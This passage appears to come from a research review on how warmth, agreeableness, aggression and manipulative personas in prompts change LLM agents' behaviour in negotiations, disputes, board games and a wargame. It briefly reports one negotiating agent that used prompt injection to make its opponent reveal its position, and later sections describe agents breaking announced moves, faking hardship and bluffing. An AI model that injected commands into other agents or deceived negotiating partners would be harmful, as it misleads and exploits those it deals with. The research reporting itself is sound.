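| Joint points, several issues, all talks | 2,878 | 3,425 | 2,910* |
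| Joint points, several issues, deals only | 4,296 | 4,297* | 4,284 |

Warm agents did better overall because they closed more deals. In negotiations over several issues, agents at the top of the warmth scale reached a deal 73% of the time instead of 57%, but got about 3% fewer points per deal. Because roughly a third of all negotiations failed, the extra deals were worth far more than the points lost on each one. Dominant agents got about 2% more points per deal but closed hardly any more deals, and their overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

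Warmth seems to have done little to help agents find better trades. Pairs that reached a deal earned close to 4,300 joint points whatever their personalities, and this total typically varied by only about 2%. Warm agents created more value mainly by reaching deals more often. Dominant agents created trivially less value per deal.

The paper's abstract states more generally that, among agents that reached a deal, warm ones claimed less value and dominant ones claimed more. The regressions support this for the two scenarios with several issues. In the chair sale, where dominance should in theory matter most, the coefficients for warmth and dominance have the same signs, but neither is significant.

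Warmth also improved the impression that an agent left on its partner, which Vaccaro and colleagues measured with a questionnaire for negotiators that the other agents answered. In a parallel test, 259 people negotiated against the submitted agents, and their ratings correlated with the agents' ratings at 0.54. So a warm agent would probably also make a better impression on a human partner, although the correlation does not show what terms a person would accept from it.

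Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation between individual negotiations in points, value created and partners' impressions. Much of the rest presumably came from the opponent, the role and the rest of the prompt. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, planting commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, but its partners' ratings were in the bottom 4%. Thorough preparation seems to have mattered more than either trait. The agent with the best all-round results was told to analyse its role, priorities, price limits and opponent before the talks began and to keep this analysis hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its partners' impressions.

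The results also do not show that warmth caused the extra deals, because participants chose how warm to make their prompts. Those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. One entry, "Loser", consists of the instruction "Be the worst negotiator possible" and scored 0 on both scales, so the regression counts any deals it lost as evidence against coldness.

### Assigning the traits at random

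To get around this problem, Vaccaro and Curhan propose "personality engineering", in which the researcher, rather than the participant, chooses how warm and how dominant each agent will be, for example 50 out of 100 on both scales. The researcher applies these settings through the agent's prompt, example dialogues or fine-tuning, then uses questionnaires, human ratings and an analysis of the agent's messages to check whether it behaves as intended. If the researcher assigns settings at random and keeps the rest of the prompt the same, differences in results must come from the settings or from chance.

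This is hard to do in studies of people, because their traits come with other differences in skill, age or experience. Some kinds of people are also scarce. Cohen and colleagues had only nine disagreeable people in their hiring scenarios, but they could make half of their simulated candidates disagreeable. Researchers can instruct people to act warmly or dominantly, but each person interprets the instruction differently and may stop following it when the other side becomes hostile. Very few people can be very warm and very dominant at once, although many negotiation theories recommend it.

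Randomly assigning personas to agents would also allow experiments that need far more negotiations than researchers could run with people. Five levels of warmth and five of dominance give 25 personas, and 625 pairings if each persona takes each role against every other and against itself. Varying whether there is room for trade and which side has the better alternative raises this to 2,500 combinations. Running each one 50 times would take 125,000 negotiations, about as many as in the competition. With people who each negotiate once, the same design would need 250,000 participants.

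Such a design could test whether warmth gets better deals when there is more room for trade, and whether dominance gets better deals only against submissive partners. Vaccaro and Curhan also suggest switching an agent from warm to dominant partway through a negotiation, since warmth might help most while the two sides build trust and dominance might help most while they settle the terms. A researcher could also keep the agent's persona the same and vary whether its partner is a person or another agent.

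The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment of its own. Its argument depends on agents keeping to their assigned settings, which earlier evidence supports only in part. In two of the three versions of GPT-3.5, Phelps and Russell's altruistic agents cooperated less with partners who defected. Han, Kwon and Gratch, in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave agents identical personality prompts in four situations, including a negotiation and a group decision, and found that the agents' language, behaviour and emotional tone differed between situations. A researcher who confirms an agent's warmth setting of 70 in small talk may therefore see a different level of warmth when the agent negotiates.

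Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge some of these limits. A step from 60 to 70 may change behaviour more or less than a step from 70 to 80, and the same numbers may produce different behaviour in another model. Random assignment can still show that a given prompt caused more deals in a given model, but not that the scale behind the prompt measures warmth evenly or that naturally warm people would get the same deals.

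## Do personality-prompted negotiators behave like people with those traits?

Negotiations between agents are evidence about people only if an agreeable agent bargains the way an agreeable person would. To check this, researchers need people and models in the same negotiation. Two studies used *KODIS*, a collection of text-chat disputes in which 4,061 people from more than 75 countries acted out a quarrel between a buyer and a seller (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025).

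### A quarrel over a jersey

The buyer bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller insists that the listing was accurate and that all sales are final. Each side reads a different version of events and learns that the other has posted a hostile review. They can settle the refund, the two reviews and who apologises.

Before the chat, each person divides 100 points among the issues according to how much they care about each. The points they win determine a bonus of up to $3. Anyone whose dispute ends without a deal gets $0.70, so walking away pays better than a deal worth less than about 23 points.

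Anger often wins a concession in ordinary bargaining because it signals that someone has reached their limit, but in a dispute it tends to provoke anger in return. About 18% of the KODIS disputes ended with one side walking away, compared with 3.5% in a similar collection of ordinary bargaining chats.

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* compares 248 of these disputes, all between two people with complete Big Five scores, with disputes between two agents. The researchers sampled each agent's level of each trait on a six-step scale, in the proportions found among the people, then turned the levels into adjectives using Huang and Hadfi's method for bargaining agents. The agents as a group therefore had the same spread of traits as the people, although no agent copied a particular person.

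The researchers ran 500 disputes on GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4, and 250 each on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all models from 2024 or early 2025. The prompt also told the agents to discuss at least three issues and to offer a trade-off whenever they rejected a proposal. Hale and colleagues mention no such rules for people.

### Agreeable models lost points

For people and for each model, the researchers estimated how a player's own traits, the partner's traits and the role affected the final score, which runs from 0 to 100. The table shows how much the score changes with one more step of each trait and how much it differs between the two roles. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

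| | People | GPT-4o mini | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +0.69* | −4.38 | −4.48 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | −2.18* | +1.67 | +0.20* | +0.33* |
| Conscientiousness | +2.02* | −0.31* | +1.72 | +0.28* |
| Neuroticism | −0.14* | −1.02* | −1.10* | −0.01* |
| Openness | −1.04* | +0.08* | +1.94 | +0.64* |
| Seller instead of buyer | −6.4 | +33.7 | −10.6 | −24.1 |

No trait predicted people's scores, but in all three models, more agreeable agents scored lower. For GPT-4o mini, the difference between the bottom and the top of the agreeableness scale comes to about 22 points. Its sellers also did far better than its buyers, while among people the buyers did slightly better.

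The paper reports a penalty for GPT-4o mini of 2.62 points per step for buyers and 3.32 for sellers. The seller figure is probably too small, because the same analysis estimates the difference between the roles at 3.40, which would put the sellers' penalty at about 6. A seller penalty near 6 is also needed for the two roles to average to the overall 4.38.

The human estimate for agreeableness is not significant, but an effect may still exist, since the 95% range is roughly −2.6 to +4.0 points per step. If a step means about the same for people and models, the human data are evidence against a penalty as large as GPT-4o mini's or Gemini's, but Claude's penalty falls just inside the range.

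The experiment's design may also explain some of the models' penalty for agreeableness. Agreeable people in KODIS cared more about an apology, so the researchers gave agreeable agents a greater interest in one and set the other priorities at random. If an apology is harder to get than a refund or a deleted review, an agreeable agent will score lower even when it bargains like the others.

### Accepting, walking away and hitting back

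Among people, each extra point of neuroticism lowered the odds of accepting an offer by about 23%. Claude's agents accepted less often when they were extraverted, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini showed no overall trait effect. The closest match was that more agreeable buyers accepted less often, both among people and in GPT-4o mini, possibly because they were the ones who made the final offer.

The paper also reports that people accepted more often when their partner was neurotic, and suggests that they were appeasing the partner. But when a dispute ends in a deal, one side accepts the other's last offer, so anything that makes one side less likely to accept makes the other more likely to. The two estimates (−0.26 and +0.27) are nearly equal and opposite.

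The results for walking away are mirrored in the same way. In GPT-4o mini the more open agent tended to be the one who left, and in Gemini the more neurotic one. Claude's agents never left. No trait significantly predicted walking away among people, but at most about 32 of the 248 human disputes ended this way. The human estimate for neuroticism is about three times the size of Gemini's and has the opposite sign, so there are too few data to show whether people and models differ.

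To compare tactics, the researchers had GPT-4o label each statement. Proposals, concessions, shared interests and optimism counted as cooperative, and threats, accusations and appeals to rules as competitive. The labels were 81% accurate against hand-checked conversations. The table lists the speaker's traits that significantly changed the reply, with a plus where the trait made that reply more common.

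| Reply | People | GPT-4o mini | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, to a cooperative move | openness + | agreeableness + | extraversion +, agreeableness + | agreeableness + |
| Competitive, to a competitive move | none | agreeableness −, extraversion +, neuroticism + | none | agreeableness −, neuroticism + |
| Competitive, to any other move | none | agreeableness − | none | agreeableness −, neuroticism + |
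| Not competitive, to a competitive move | none | agreeableness + | extraversion + | none |

Claude's entries in the top two rows come from the paper's full results. The summary table omits them, and the paper concludes that Claude matched people in how it responded to competitive moves.

The models behave much as textbooks would suggest, with agreeable agents returning kindness and holding back from attack. People seem less predictable, partly because the human sample is smaller. The estimated effect of agreeableness on hitting back is −3.12 for people and −1.46 for GPT-4o mini, but only the GPT-4o mini estimate, which is based on twice as many disputes, is significant. Across the nine outcomes, the researchers tested 90 trait effects in people and found seven significant, when chance alone would produce four or five. The paper's claim that neuroticism is the strongest predictor in people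 therefore has little support.

### Anger without the walkout

In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, an earlier study of the same 248 disputes, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) asked whether simulated conversations as a whole resembled human ones. They simulated 250 disputes on each of four models, sampling personality profiles in the same way.

| | Average rounds | Ended in a walkout | Average gap between the two scores |
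|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3 | 18% | 25.1 |

No model was closest to people on every measure. GPT-4.1 was closest in how much the two sides adapted their wording to each other and in how anger rose and fell over a conversation. It tied with Claude for closest in the use of words typical of disputes, such as words about money. Gemini was closest in the use of words linked to negotiating tactics, though by a small margin.

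Claude's mix of tactics was by far the closest to people's. Two human disputes typically differ in their mix of tactics by 0.127, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means entirely different. The difference between Claude's disputes and human ones was only 0.018 away from that figure, while the other models were 0.102 to 0.125 away. In the later study, people began by arguing over the facts and then moved on to proposals, while most models made proposals from the start. Claude partly followed the human order.

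All four models expressed more anger than people did. GPT-4.1 was closest to the human level, at about 64% above it, while Claude expressed more than twice as much anger as people. Yet Claude's agents never walked out. The human disputes that ended in a walkout were those in which the seller returned the buyer's anger and the buyer then grew angrier. A mediator who practised on Claude would therefore see disputes that sound angrier than real ones but always end in a deal.

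Neither study describes a run without personality profiles. The results therefore show how closely these models resembled people, but not whether the profiles increased that resemblance.

### The same persona in another task

Han and colleagues kept the persona fixed and changed the task. They described each agent as high or low on a single trait and paired it with an agent that had no personality. In the jersey dispute, the agent played the buyer and began by asking for a full refund. Highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns. Disagreeable and highly neurotic buyers had given up less than 10% for most of the dispute, and open and extraverted buyers ended up giving up around 20 to 25%.

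In another task, the two agents had to agree on the order in which to rescue five artworks from a fire. They started from opposite rankings, so an agent that gave in completely would move its items by 12 places in total. Agreeable and open agents moved theirs by 6 or 7, roughly halfway, and their opposites by fewer than 3. These are the shares of conversations that ended in agreement:

| Trait | Dispute, high | Dispute, low | Rescue, high | Rescue, low |
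|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |

Agreeableness went with more agreements in both tasks, but extraversion and neuroticism went with fewer in the dispute and more in the rescue. The agreement rates differ in steps of 10 percentage points, which suggests about ten conversations per condition. With so few, only the neuroticism gap in the rescue task is hard to attribute to chance, and one gap of that size among ten comparisons is not very surprising. The low agreement rates in the dispute are a clearer difference from people, who settled more than 80% of their disputes in KODIS.

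Agreeableness may carry over because its description names behaviour. The high version includes "cooperative" and the low version "argumentative" and "hostile", whereas words like "insecure" or "energetic" don't indicate what to do next. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites earlier work which found that persona effects carry over between tasks when the words of the description map onto actions.

The task also affected how clearly the traits showed in the agents' language. When a language model rated the conversations, agents prompted to be high or low in a trait differed most in small talk and the rescue task, and less in the dispute. *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, found the same for extraverts and introverts and suggested that agents express less personality when they have a concrete goal.

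Psychologists expect a trait to look different in different situations. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, give the example of agreeableness, which may appear as reassurance in one setting and compromise in another. Han and colleagues see their agents' variation as similar adaptation rather than inconsistency. But they had no human data for comparison, so the agents may have adapted in ways that people would not.

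### What an exaggerated trait does to a forecast

Suppose an online marketplace uses GPT-4o mini to simulate customers and predict which ones will drop a refund claim. Two simulated customers three steps apart in agreeableness would differ by about 8 points at the buyers' rate, so the company might well write separate scripts for agreeable and disagreeable customers. But agreeableness did not predict who did well among the people in KODIS. The error is easy to miss because the average simulated customer could still be realistic. Many of the checks on simulated participants listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) compare averages or distributions, and a simulator can pass those even if its trait effects are much too large.

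Personas can still make simulations more realistic. *Outraged AI* (2025) gave agents on four models the demographic details and five trait scores of 1,017 real participants. These agents' emotions and choices followed the human pattern more closely than those of agents without a persona. Social value orientation profiles also moved models closer to human play in the Centipede Game. Neither result shows that the effect of any single trait matched its size in people.

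Defenders of such simulations could argue that the comparison is unfair to the models. An agent has fifteen adjectives describing its character in its prompt throughout the dispute, while a person's questionnaire score sums up years of conduct, and the person's traits have little chance to show in one anonymous, paid role-play about a jersey. Human results also vary from study to study. *Data sharing as social dilemma* cites one social dilemma experiment that links cooperation to high agreeableness and low extraversion, another that links it only to high agreeableness, and another that links it to high neuroticism and low conscientiousness. The models' penalty for agreeableness also has some support outside KODIS, because agreeable people tend to earn less, and *Examining Equity Sensitivity* suggests poor bargaining as a reason.

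Measurement error in the questionnaire makes this reply stronger. If half of the variation in people's agreeableness scores were noise, the true effect would be about twice the estimate, and its range would widen to roughly −5 to +8 points per step, which includes the results for all three models.

The reply works better if the goal is to illustrate a trait than if it is to forecast what a person will do. A forecast depends on how much agreeableness affects a single dispute, where mood, stakes and the other side's behaviour also matter, and a prompt that states the trait outright gives it more influence than it would have in a person. Milder wording might help, but the agents' prompts already put "a bit" before the adjectives for the weakest levels, and the effect per step was still too large in at least two of the three models. Explicit prompts also cannot explain why GPT-4o mini's sellers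 did so much better than its buyers, since both roles drew their traits from the same distribution. To test the reply directly, researchers could have the same people argue several disputes and compare the models with each person's average.

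## Does an aggressive persona make a model attack?

In the games described so far, the worst a hostile player could do was defect or refuse a deal. Other games let a player attack an opponent directly, by knocking them out for a few turns, capturing a piece or ordering a ship to open fire. Researchers can count these attacks and check whether a hostile persona produces more of them and a peaceful one fewer.

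### Cooperative agents that would not attack

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) used Commons Harvest, a game from Google DeepMind's Melting Pot collection. Players walk around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. New apples grow only near existing ones, so a tree that loses its last apple stops producing. Players can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for five steps. A hit earns no points directly, but it leaves more apples for everyone else and can stop a player from stripping a tree.

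Three agents shared a map with six trees. GPT-4 chose their actions, and GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection. The researchers ran ten games in each of five conditions. In one condition, the agents had no personality. In the other four, all three were cooperative or all three were selfish, with or without a short description of what the personality meant in this game.

The agents without a personality earned the most, followed by the selfish ones and then the cooperative ones. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of attacks, which was lowest among the cooperative agents. GPT-4 apparently treated cooperation as incompatible with attacking, even when attacking was the only way to stop an uncooperative player.

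That explanation fits the counts, but all three agents in these groups had the same personality, so there was no obvious wrongdoer. Attacks could still have helped by taking one of the three harvesters off the map for a while. Cooperative agents didn't make up for the missing attacks by sparing the trees. When the nearest apple was the last one on its tree, agents in all five conditions moved towards it about equally often.

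The selfish persona changed behaviour less. Mosquera and colleagues suggest that the models partly disregarded it, but the prompts may also explain the result. The planning prompt asked every agent, whatever its personality, for a plan to "maximize its wellbeing", and the action prompt asked which opportunities would benefit it most in the long term. Agents without a personality therefore already had instructions to look after themselves, so "selfish" added little, whereas "cooperative" conflicted with those instructions. Selfish agents that were also given a description of selfish behaviour attacked less and explored more, which the researchers could not explain.

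With only one tree on the map, cooperative agents picked more slowly and the tree lasted slightly longer, but they earned no more than the others. In another experiment, two agents faced two bots trained with reinforcement learning to strip trees and attack. The bots attacked almost five times as often as the agents and earned more, though the agents' shots were more than twice as likely to hit.

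Information about another player had a clearer effect than any persona. In one scenario, the researchers told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish and a danger to the trees. Even though the other two had been given no personality, they aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen targets at random. A later section covers groups with mixed dispositions, including negotiations with greedy or hostile members.

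### Pacifists and sociopaths in a simulated crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 human players, who had national security backgrounds, worked in 48 teams to advise the US President. Each team first set the rules for opening fire, including whether an AI-enabled weapon could fire by itself. Then, after that weapon had killed Chinese fishermen, the team chose a response from a list that ran from diplomacy to invasion.

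GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, 80 times for each version of the prompt. In each game, one model wrote the whole discussion among six team members and then stated the team's choices. The prompt described each member's background, such as age, gender and profession. Varying the mix of backgrounds did not significantly change any model's choice of any action.

They then tried extreme personas, describing every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or every member as an "aggressive sociopath". Again they found no significant difference in how often teams made either move, for any of the three models. With 80 games per persona, the rate of an action that teams choose half the time would have to change by about 15 percentage points to count as significant. The experiment could therefore have missed a small effect, but one would expect personas this different to have a large one.

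Other changes to the prompt did alter the choices. Some runs left out the President's three priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels about 17 percentage points more often when the prompt included them. All three models also responded to whether China was escalating or holding back. The traits that made no difference belonged to the players' own side, so *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of newer models in simulated nuclear crises, wrongly describes the wargame as showing that models could not represent differences between opponents.

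The format probably explains much of the null result. In the simulated discussions, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", each member spoke about once and rarely disagreed, and prompts that asked for more argument did not help. The prompt also gave the members offices, such as Deputy Secretary of Defense, and asked the model to make them behave as much like real people as possible, which conflicts with making them all sociopaths. The researchers suggest that a separate model for each player might do better. The experiment is good evidence against having one model write a whole committee, but weaker evidence about a single agent with an aggressive persona.

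The human teams did behave as though they had dispositions. After an aggressive first move, they had a 94% chance of an aggressive second one, compared with 65% after a move that calmed the situation. GPT-4 came closest to this pattern, with 99% and 73%, but it may have been consistent simply because it was continuing a transcript that already contained the first move. The definition of "aggressive" is also broad, and for the second move it includes gathering foreign intelligence and deterring China to preserve the status quo.

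### Telling a Ludo player to capture

In the board game Ludo, each player races four pieces around a track, and a piece that lands on an opponent's piece sends it back to the start. Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, gave six models 480 prepared positions and asked for one move in each. The prompt for their aggressive persona includes the instruction "Prioritize capturing opponent pieces whenever possible" and ranks attacking above protecting one's own pieces or bringing them home. Jain and Kumar expected this persona to raise the capture rate wherever a capture competed with another good move.

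The table gives the share of legal moves that captured a piece, first with no persona and then with the aggressive one, in three types of position. The search program looks a few moves ahead and is the standard of good play.

| Player | Capture, no rival option | Capture or reach a safe square | Capture or bring a piece home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 50% → 28% | 42% → 15% | 20% → 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% → 67% | 61% → 71% | 0% → 14% |
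| DeepSeek-Chat | 15% → 17% | 10% → 20% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% → 90% | 66% → 84% | 12% → 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 22% → 16% | 29% → 19% | 95% → 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29% → 16% | 34% → 14% | 100% → 100% |
| Search program | 88% | 98% | 0% |
| Random legal moves | 45% | 63% | 48% |

Captures rose in nine of the 18 comparisons, fell in seven and stayed at 100% in two. There are 40 positions of each type, so a change of 10 points is about four moves, and Jain and Kumar give no confidence intervals. Only Qwen 2.5 7B captured more often in all three types. But it broke the rules in at least half of the positions of each type when it had no persona, so each of its percentages without one is based on 20 or fewer valid moves.

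Qwen-Plus changed the most, and in the strangest way. With the aggressive persona, it nearly always chose to capture instead of bringing a piece home, as the persona requires. But when the alternative was a safe square, and even when no other option competed with the capture, it captured less often than it did without the persona.

Claude 3.5 Haiku captured more often under the aggressive persona in the first two columns, but most of the increase seems to come from having any persona in the prompt. When nothing competed with the capture, its capture rate rose from 53% to 90% under the aggressive persona, but also to 85% under a cautious persona with instructions to avoid risk. When it could move to a safe square instead, it captured slightly more often under the cautious persona (88%) than under the aggressive one (84%). By contrast, all four personas that Jain and Kumar tried lowered Gemma's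 capture rate in both types of position.

Jain and Kumar conclude that persona instructions are weak and unreliable. They suggest that their greedy persona worked best because it sets a concrete goal, advancing towards home, while "be aggressive" describes a vague style. But their aggressive persona also names a concrete goal, capturing, and ranks it above everything else. The greedy persona's results are also mixed. When a piece could enter its home path, the greedy persona raised how often Haiku made that move from 82% to 93%, but lowered it from 16% to 3% for Gemma.

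A more likely problem is that the models often could not tell which move was a capture. The prompt gives the pieces' positions as numbers and does not list the legal moves. To find a capture, a model has to add the dice roll to each of its positions, compare the results with every opponent's piece and check for safe squares. DeepSeek-Chat captured every time the alternative was bringing a piece home, but only 15% of the time when nothing competed with the capture, where a random player captures 45% of the time. A preference for attacking would not produce that pattern. DeepSeek-Chat may have been choosing pieces in some other way, such as by their order in the list. If so, even a plainly worded instruction to capture would not help.

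Every player's prompt also included an instruction, just before the answer format, to choose the best legal move to win. In positions where a piece could finish, the search program never captured, so this instruction conflicted with the aggressive persona.

### From a character to a set of rules

In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) had a program make the moves, so the model did not have to read the board. Their game, PERIL, is modelled on Risk. Players place armies on a map, attack neighbouring regions and win by occupying every region. Before play, a model with a persona gave each rule in a list a weight from 0 to 100. One rule favours attacks by a force at least twice the size of the defender's, and another sets how readily the player stops attacking. The program then picked moves at random, with higher odds for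 moves the weights favoured.

The researchers compared two ways of turning a persona into weights. In the direct method, the model read the rules and set the weights itself. In the questionnaire method, the model did not see the rules. It responded in character to statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions," and a fixed key turned its responses into weights.

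The researchers chose the 50 personas, each a one-line description, for variety from a pool of 175,000. GPT-4o mini had rated each for qualities such as strategic thinking, military experience and appetite for risk, and for whether it described actions or a character. For each method, the personas played two runs of 1,225 two-player games. The table shows how closely the ratings correlated with skill when GPT-4o supplied the weights. With 50 personas, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant.

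| Rating of the persona | Questionnaire, two runs | Direct, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic thinker | 0.49, 0.40 | 0.08, 0.05 |
| Military experience | 0.41, 0.44 | 0.12, 0.03 |
| Risk taker | 0.14, 0.07 | 0.09, 0.02 |
| Describes actions, not a character | −0.04, 0.10 | 0.06, 0.15 |

In one run with the questionnaire, a geopolitical strategist ranked first and a young child laughing at a street performer ranked last. The top five also included a person afraid of throwing things away. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3 8B gave weaker ones.

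The direct method, which simply asks a model to act in accordance with a persona, did produce differences in its decisions, though Licato and colleagues conclude that such differences may not be realistic. The ranking of the 50 personas correlated at 0.52 between the method's two runs, against 0.28 for the questionnaire. If the personas had not affected the weights, the direct rankings should have changed at random from one run to the next. The direct personas made some players reliably stronger than others, but not the players their descriptions suggested.

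Both methods turned the persona into explicit rules before the game, so the experiment cannot show whether a persona needs that step to affect a model that chooses its own moves. The results do suggest that the way a persona is turned into rules matters, and that a questionnaire can capture more of a character in the rules than the model does by itself. The evidence about aggression is only indirect, because the researchers compared the personas' success at winning, not how often they attacked. Several of the rules are for choosing between strong and weak opponents, which makes no difference in a two-player game.

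### Naming an action or naming a character

These results bear on Jain and Kumar's advice that developers use concrete, measurable instructions instead of vague behavioural ones. The advice is plausible. In earlier experiments, agreeableness carried over between tasks better than other traits, perhaps because its description names behaviour. By the same logic, "capture pieces" should work better than "aggressive".

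In the last row of the PERIL table, the questionnaire method gave correlations between −0.23 and 0.25 across all four models, which shows no clear effect. This is a less direct test than it seems, because the personas described actions such as laughing at a street performer or helping clients trace their ancestors, rather than actions the game offers, such as invading a neighbour.

Better support comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers fight over territory. A unit can hold, defending its position, or move, attacking an adjacent province (*DipLLM*, 2025). In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models wasted many turns on holding, so the researchers rewrote the prompt three times to push for attacks. The last version includes the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE." The prompts assigned no character, but Mistral-Small's share of holds fell from 58.9% to 45.8%, then 40.8% and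 finally 24.1%, while its share of moves rose to 66.1%.

This effect is much larger and steadier than any in Ludo, which could be for any of several reasons. Besides naming an action, the prompts argued that attacking wins the game, and the last one added figures and further examples. The Ludo persona instead put capturing above what wins the game. Holding is also easy to avoid, since a model only has to write a different order, whereas finding a capture in Ludo takes arithmetic.

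In Commons Harvest, the word "cooperative" was enough to make agents attack less, and a description of cooperative behaviour in the game made no obvious difference to that effect. This counts against a simple rule that a persona must describe behaviour, rather than just name a character, to change what a model does. GPT-4 presumably had a firm idea of whether a cooperative person shoots at others. It should have been just as easy to infer what an aggressive sociopath would think of firing on Chinese vessels, which was one of the options in the wargame. The committee format therefore seems a better explanation of the wargame result than the persona's wording.

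The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the advice makes. Naming an action seems to help when the model can recognise the action among its options and nothing else in the prompt discourages it. A character word can also work if it clearly implies a choice that the game offers. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of wording in the same game with the same model. Jain and Kumar's positions would suit such a test. One group of runs would get only "You are aggressive", another only the order to capture, and a third both, with the legal captures marked on the board in every run.

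The test would also need a cautious persona and one unrelated to fighting. Without the cautious persona, Claude 3.5 Haiku's increase from 53% to 90% would have looked like proof that an aggressive persona makes a model attack.

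## Do ruthless or manipulative personas lead to exploitation and deception?

Ruthless or manipulative players can do harm less openly than aggressive ones, and studies often count hard bargaining, lying and exploitation as the same conduct. Suppose an item cost its seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer. A seller who opens at 80 and concedes slowly is bargaining hard, but a final price of 58 still leaves the buyer better off than no deal. A seller who invents a rival offer of 59 is lying, whatever the final price. A seller who persuades a trusting buyer to pay 65 is exploiting them, because the buyer would have done better to walk away. In a social dilemma, the equivalent of this exploitation is defecting against a partner who cooperates.

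Lying doesn't always involve exploitation, even in models without a persona. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then moved. One game was the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally and ordering the expensive dish is the selfish move. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 98.4%. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which left nobody worse off and earned them nearly 3 points each.

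The rate of broken announcements also depended on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward, but broke 61.9% of them in a game where one player must accept a loss to save the rest. Measuring a persona's effect on lying therefore requires comparing the same model in the same game with and without the persona.

### Begging and insults

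Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, gave GPT-4 two manipulative characters on their platform NegotiationArena: a desperate one that faked hardship and begged, and a cunning one that insulted its opponent. Each character moved second against a GPT-4 agent without a character in three games: swapping resources, dividing $100 with counteroffers, and the sale with limits of 40 and 60. Every pairing played each game 80 times.

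Faking desperation improved payoffs by about 20%, while acting cunning was riskier. When dividing $100, the cunning player got more than its opponent in 82% of the games that one side won, whereas without a persona the second player almost never got more than half. Yet the cunning player's average payoff was about $49, the same as without a persona, because the talks sometimes collapsed and left both sides with nothing. Those collapses count as ties, so the 82% excludes them.

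A rough calculation suggests that the insults hurt the opponent without helping the cunning player. In one game, the cunning player turned down an equal split, demanded at least $70 and ended up with $65. If that was its typical deal, its average of $49 means that about a quarter of its talks failed. Its opponent would then have averaged about $26, roughly half of what it would have got from an ordinary GPT-4 agent. Bianchi and colleagues write that both tactics raised average payoffs in all three games, but their own account of the $100 game contradicts this.

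Neither result measures lying, although the researchers could have counted lies because the platform keeps each agent's private reasoning separate from its messages. Playing the desperate character meant lying, since GPT-4 faced no hardship in the game. The cunning character could insult its opponent and make high demands without saying anything false. The opponent was also always GPT-4, and people may be less swayed by begging or quicker to leave when insulted.

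### Seven characters and one item for sale

A larger experiment, *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, used the same sale with six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each seller and buyer had one of six personas or, as a control, none. The table shows gains calculated from the average prices in 1,737 rounds. A seller's gain is the price minus 40, and a buyer's is 60 minus the price.

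| Persona | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Draws as seller | Draws as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 3.6 | 7.7 | 8% | 9% |
| Cooperative | 3.9 | 7.6 | 3% | 9% |
| Control | 7.5 | 9.0 | 9% | 8% |
| Selfish | 11.6 | 11.0 | 5% | 4% |
| Desperate | 7.5 | 13.3 | 5% | 3% |
| Cunning | 15.1 | 13.0 | 5% | 2% |
| Competitive | 16.0 | 13.6 | 4% | 4% |

The cunning persona doubled a seller's gain and raised a buyer's by almost half. But the competitive persona, which pressed hard without any instruction to mislead, did slightly better in both roles, so there is no sign that deceit brought larger gains than pressure did. The two are hard to separate, though, because a persona can lead to dishonesty even when its prompt doesn't mention it, as with Slumbers and colleagues' selfish leader. In a sample negotiation, the competitive buyer apparently bluffed, since the seller's private reasoning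 mentions its "threat about another seller" and the game has only one seller.

Begging helped buyers and did nothing for sellers. That fits the earlier experiment, where the beggar in the sale was also the buyer.

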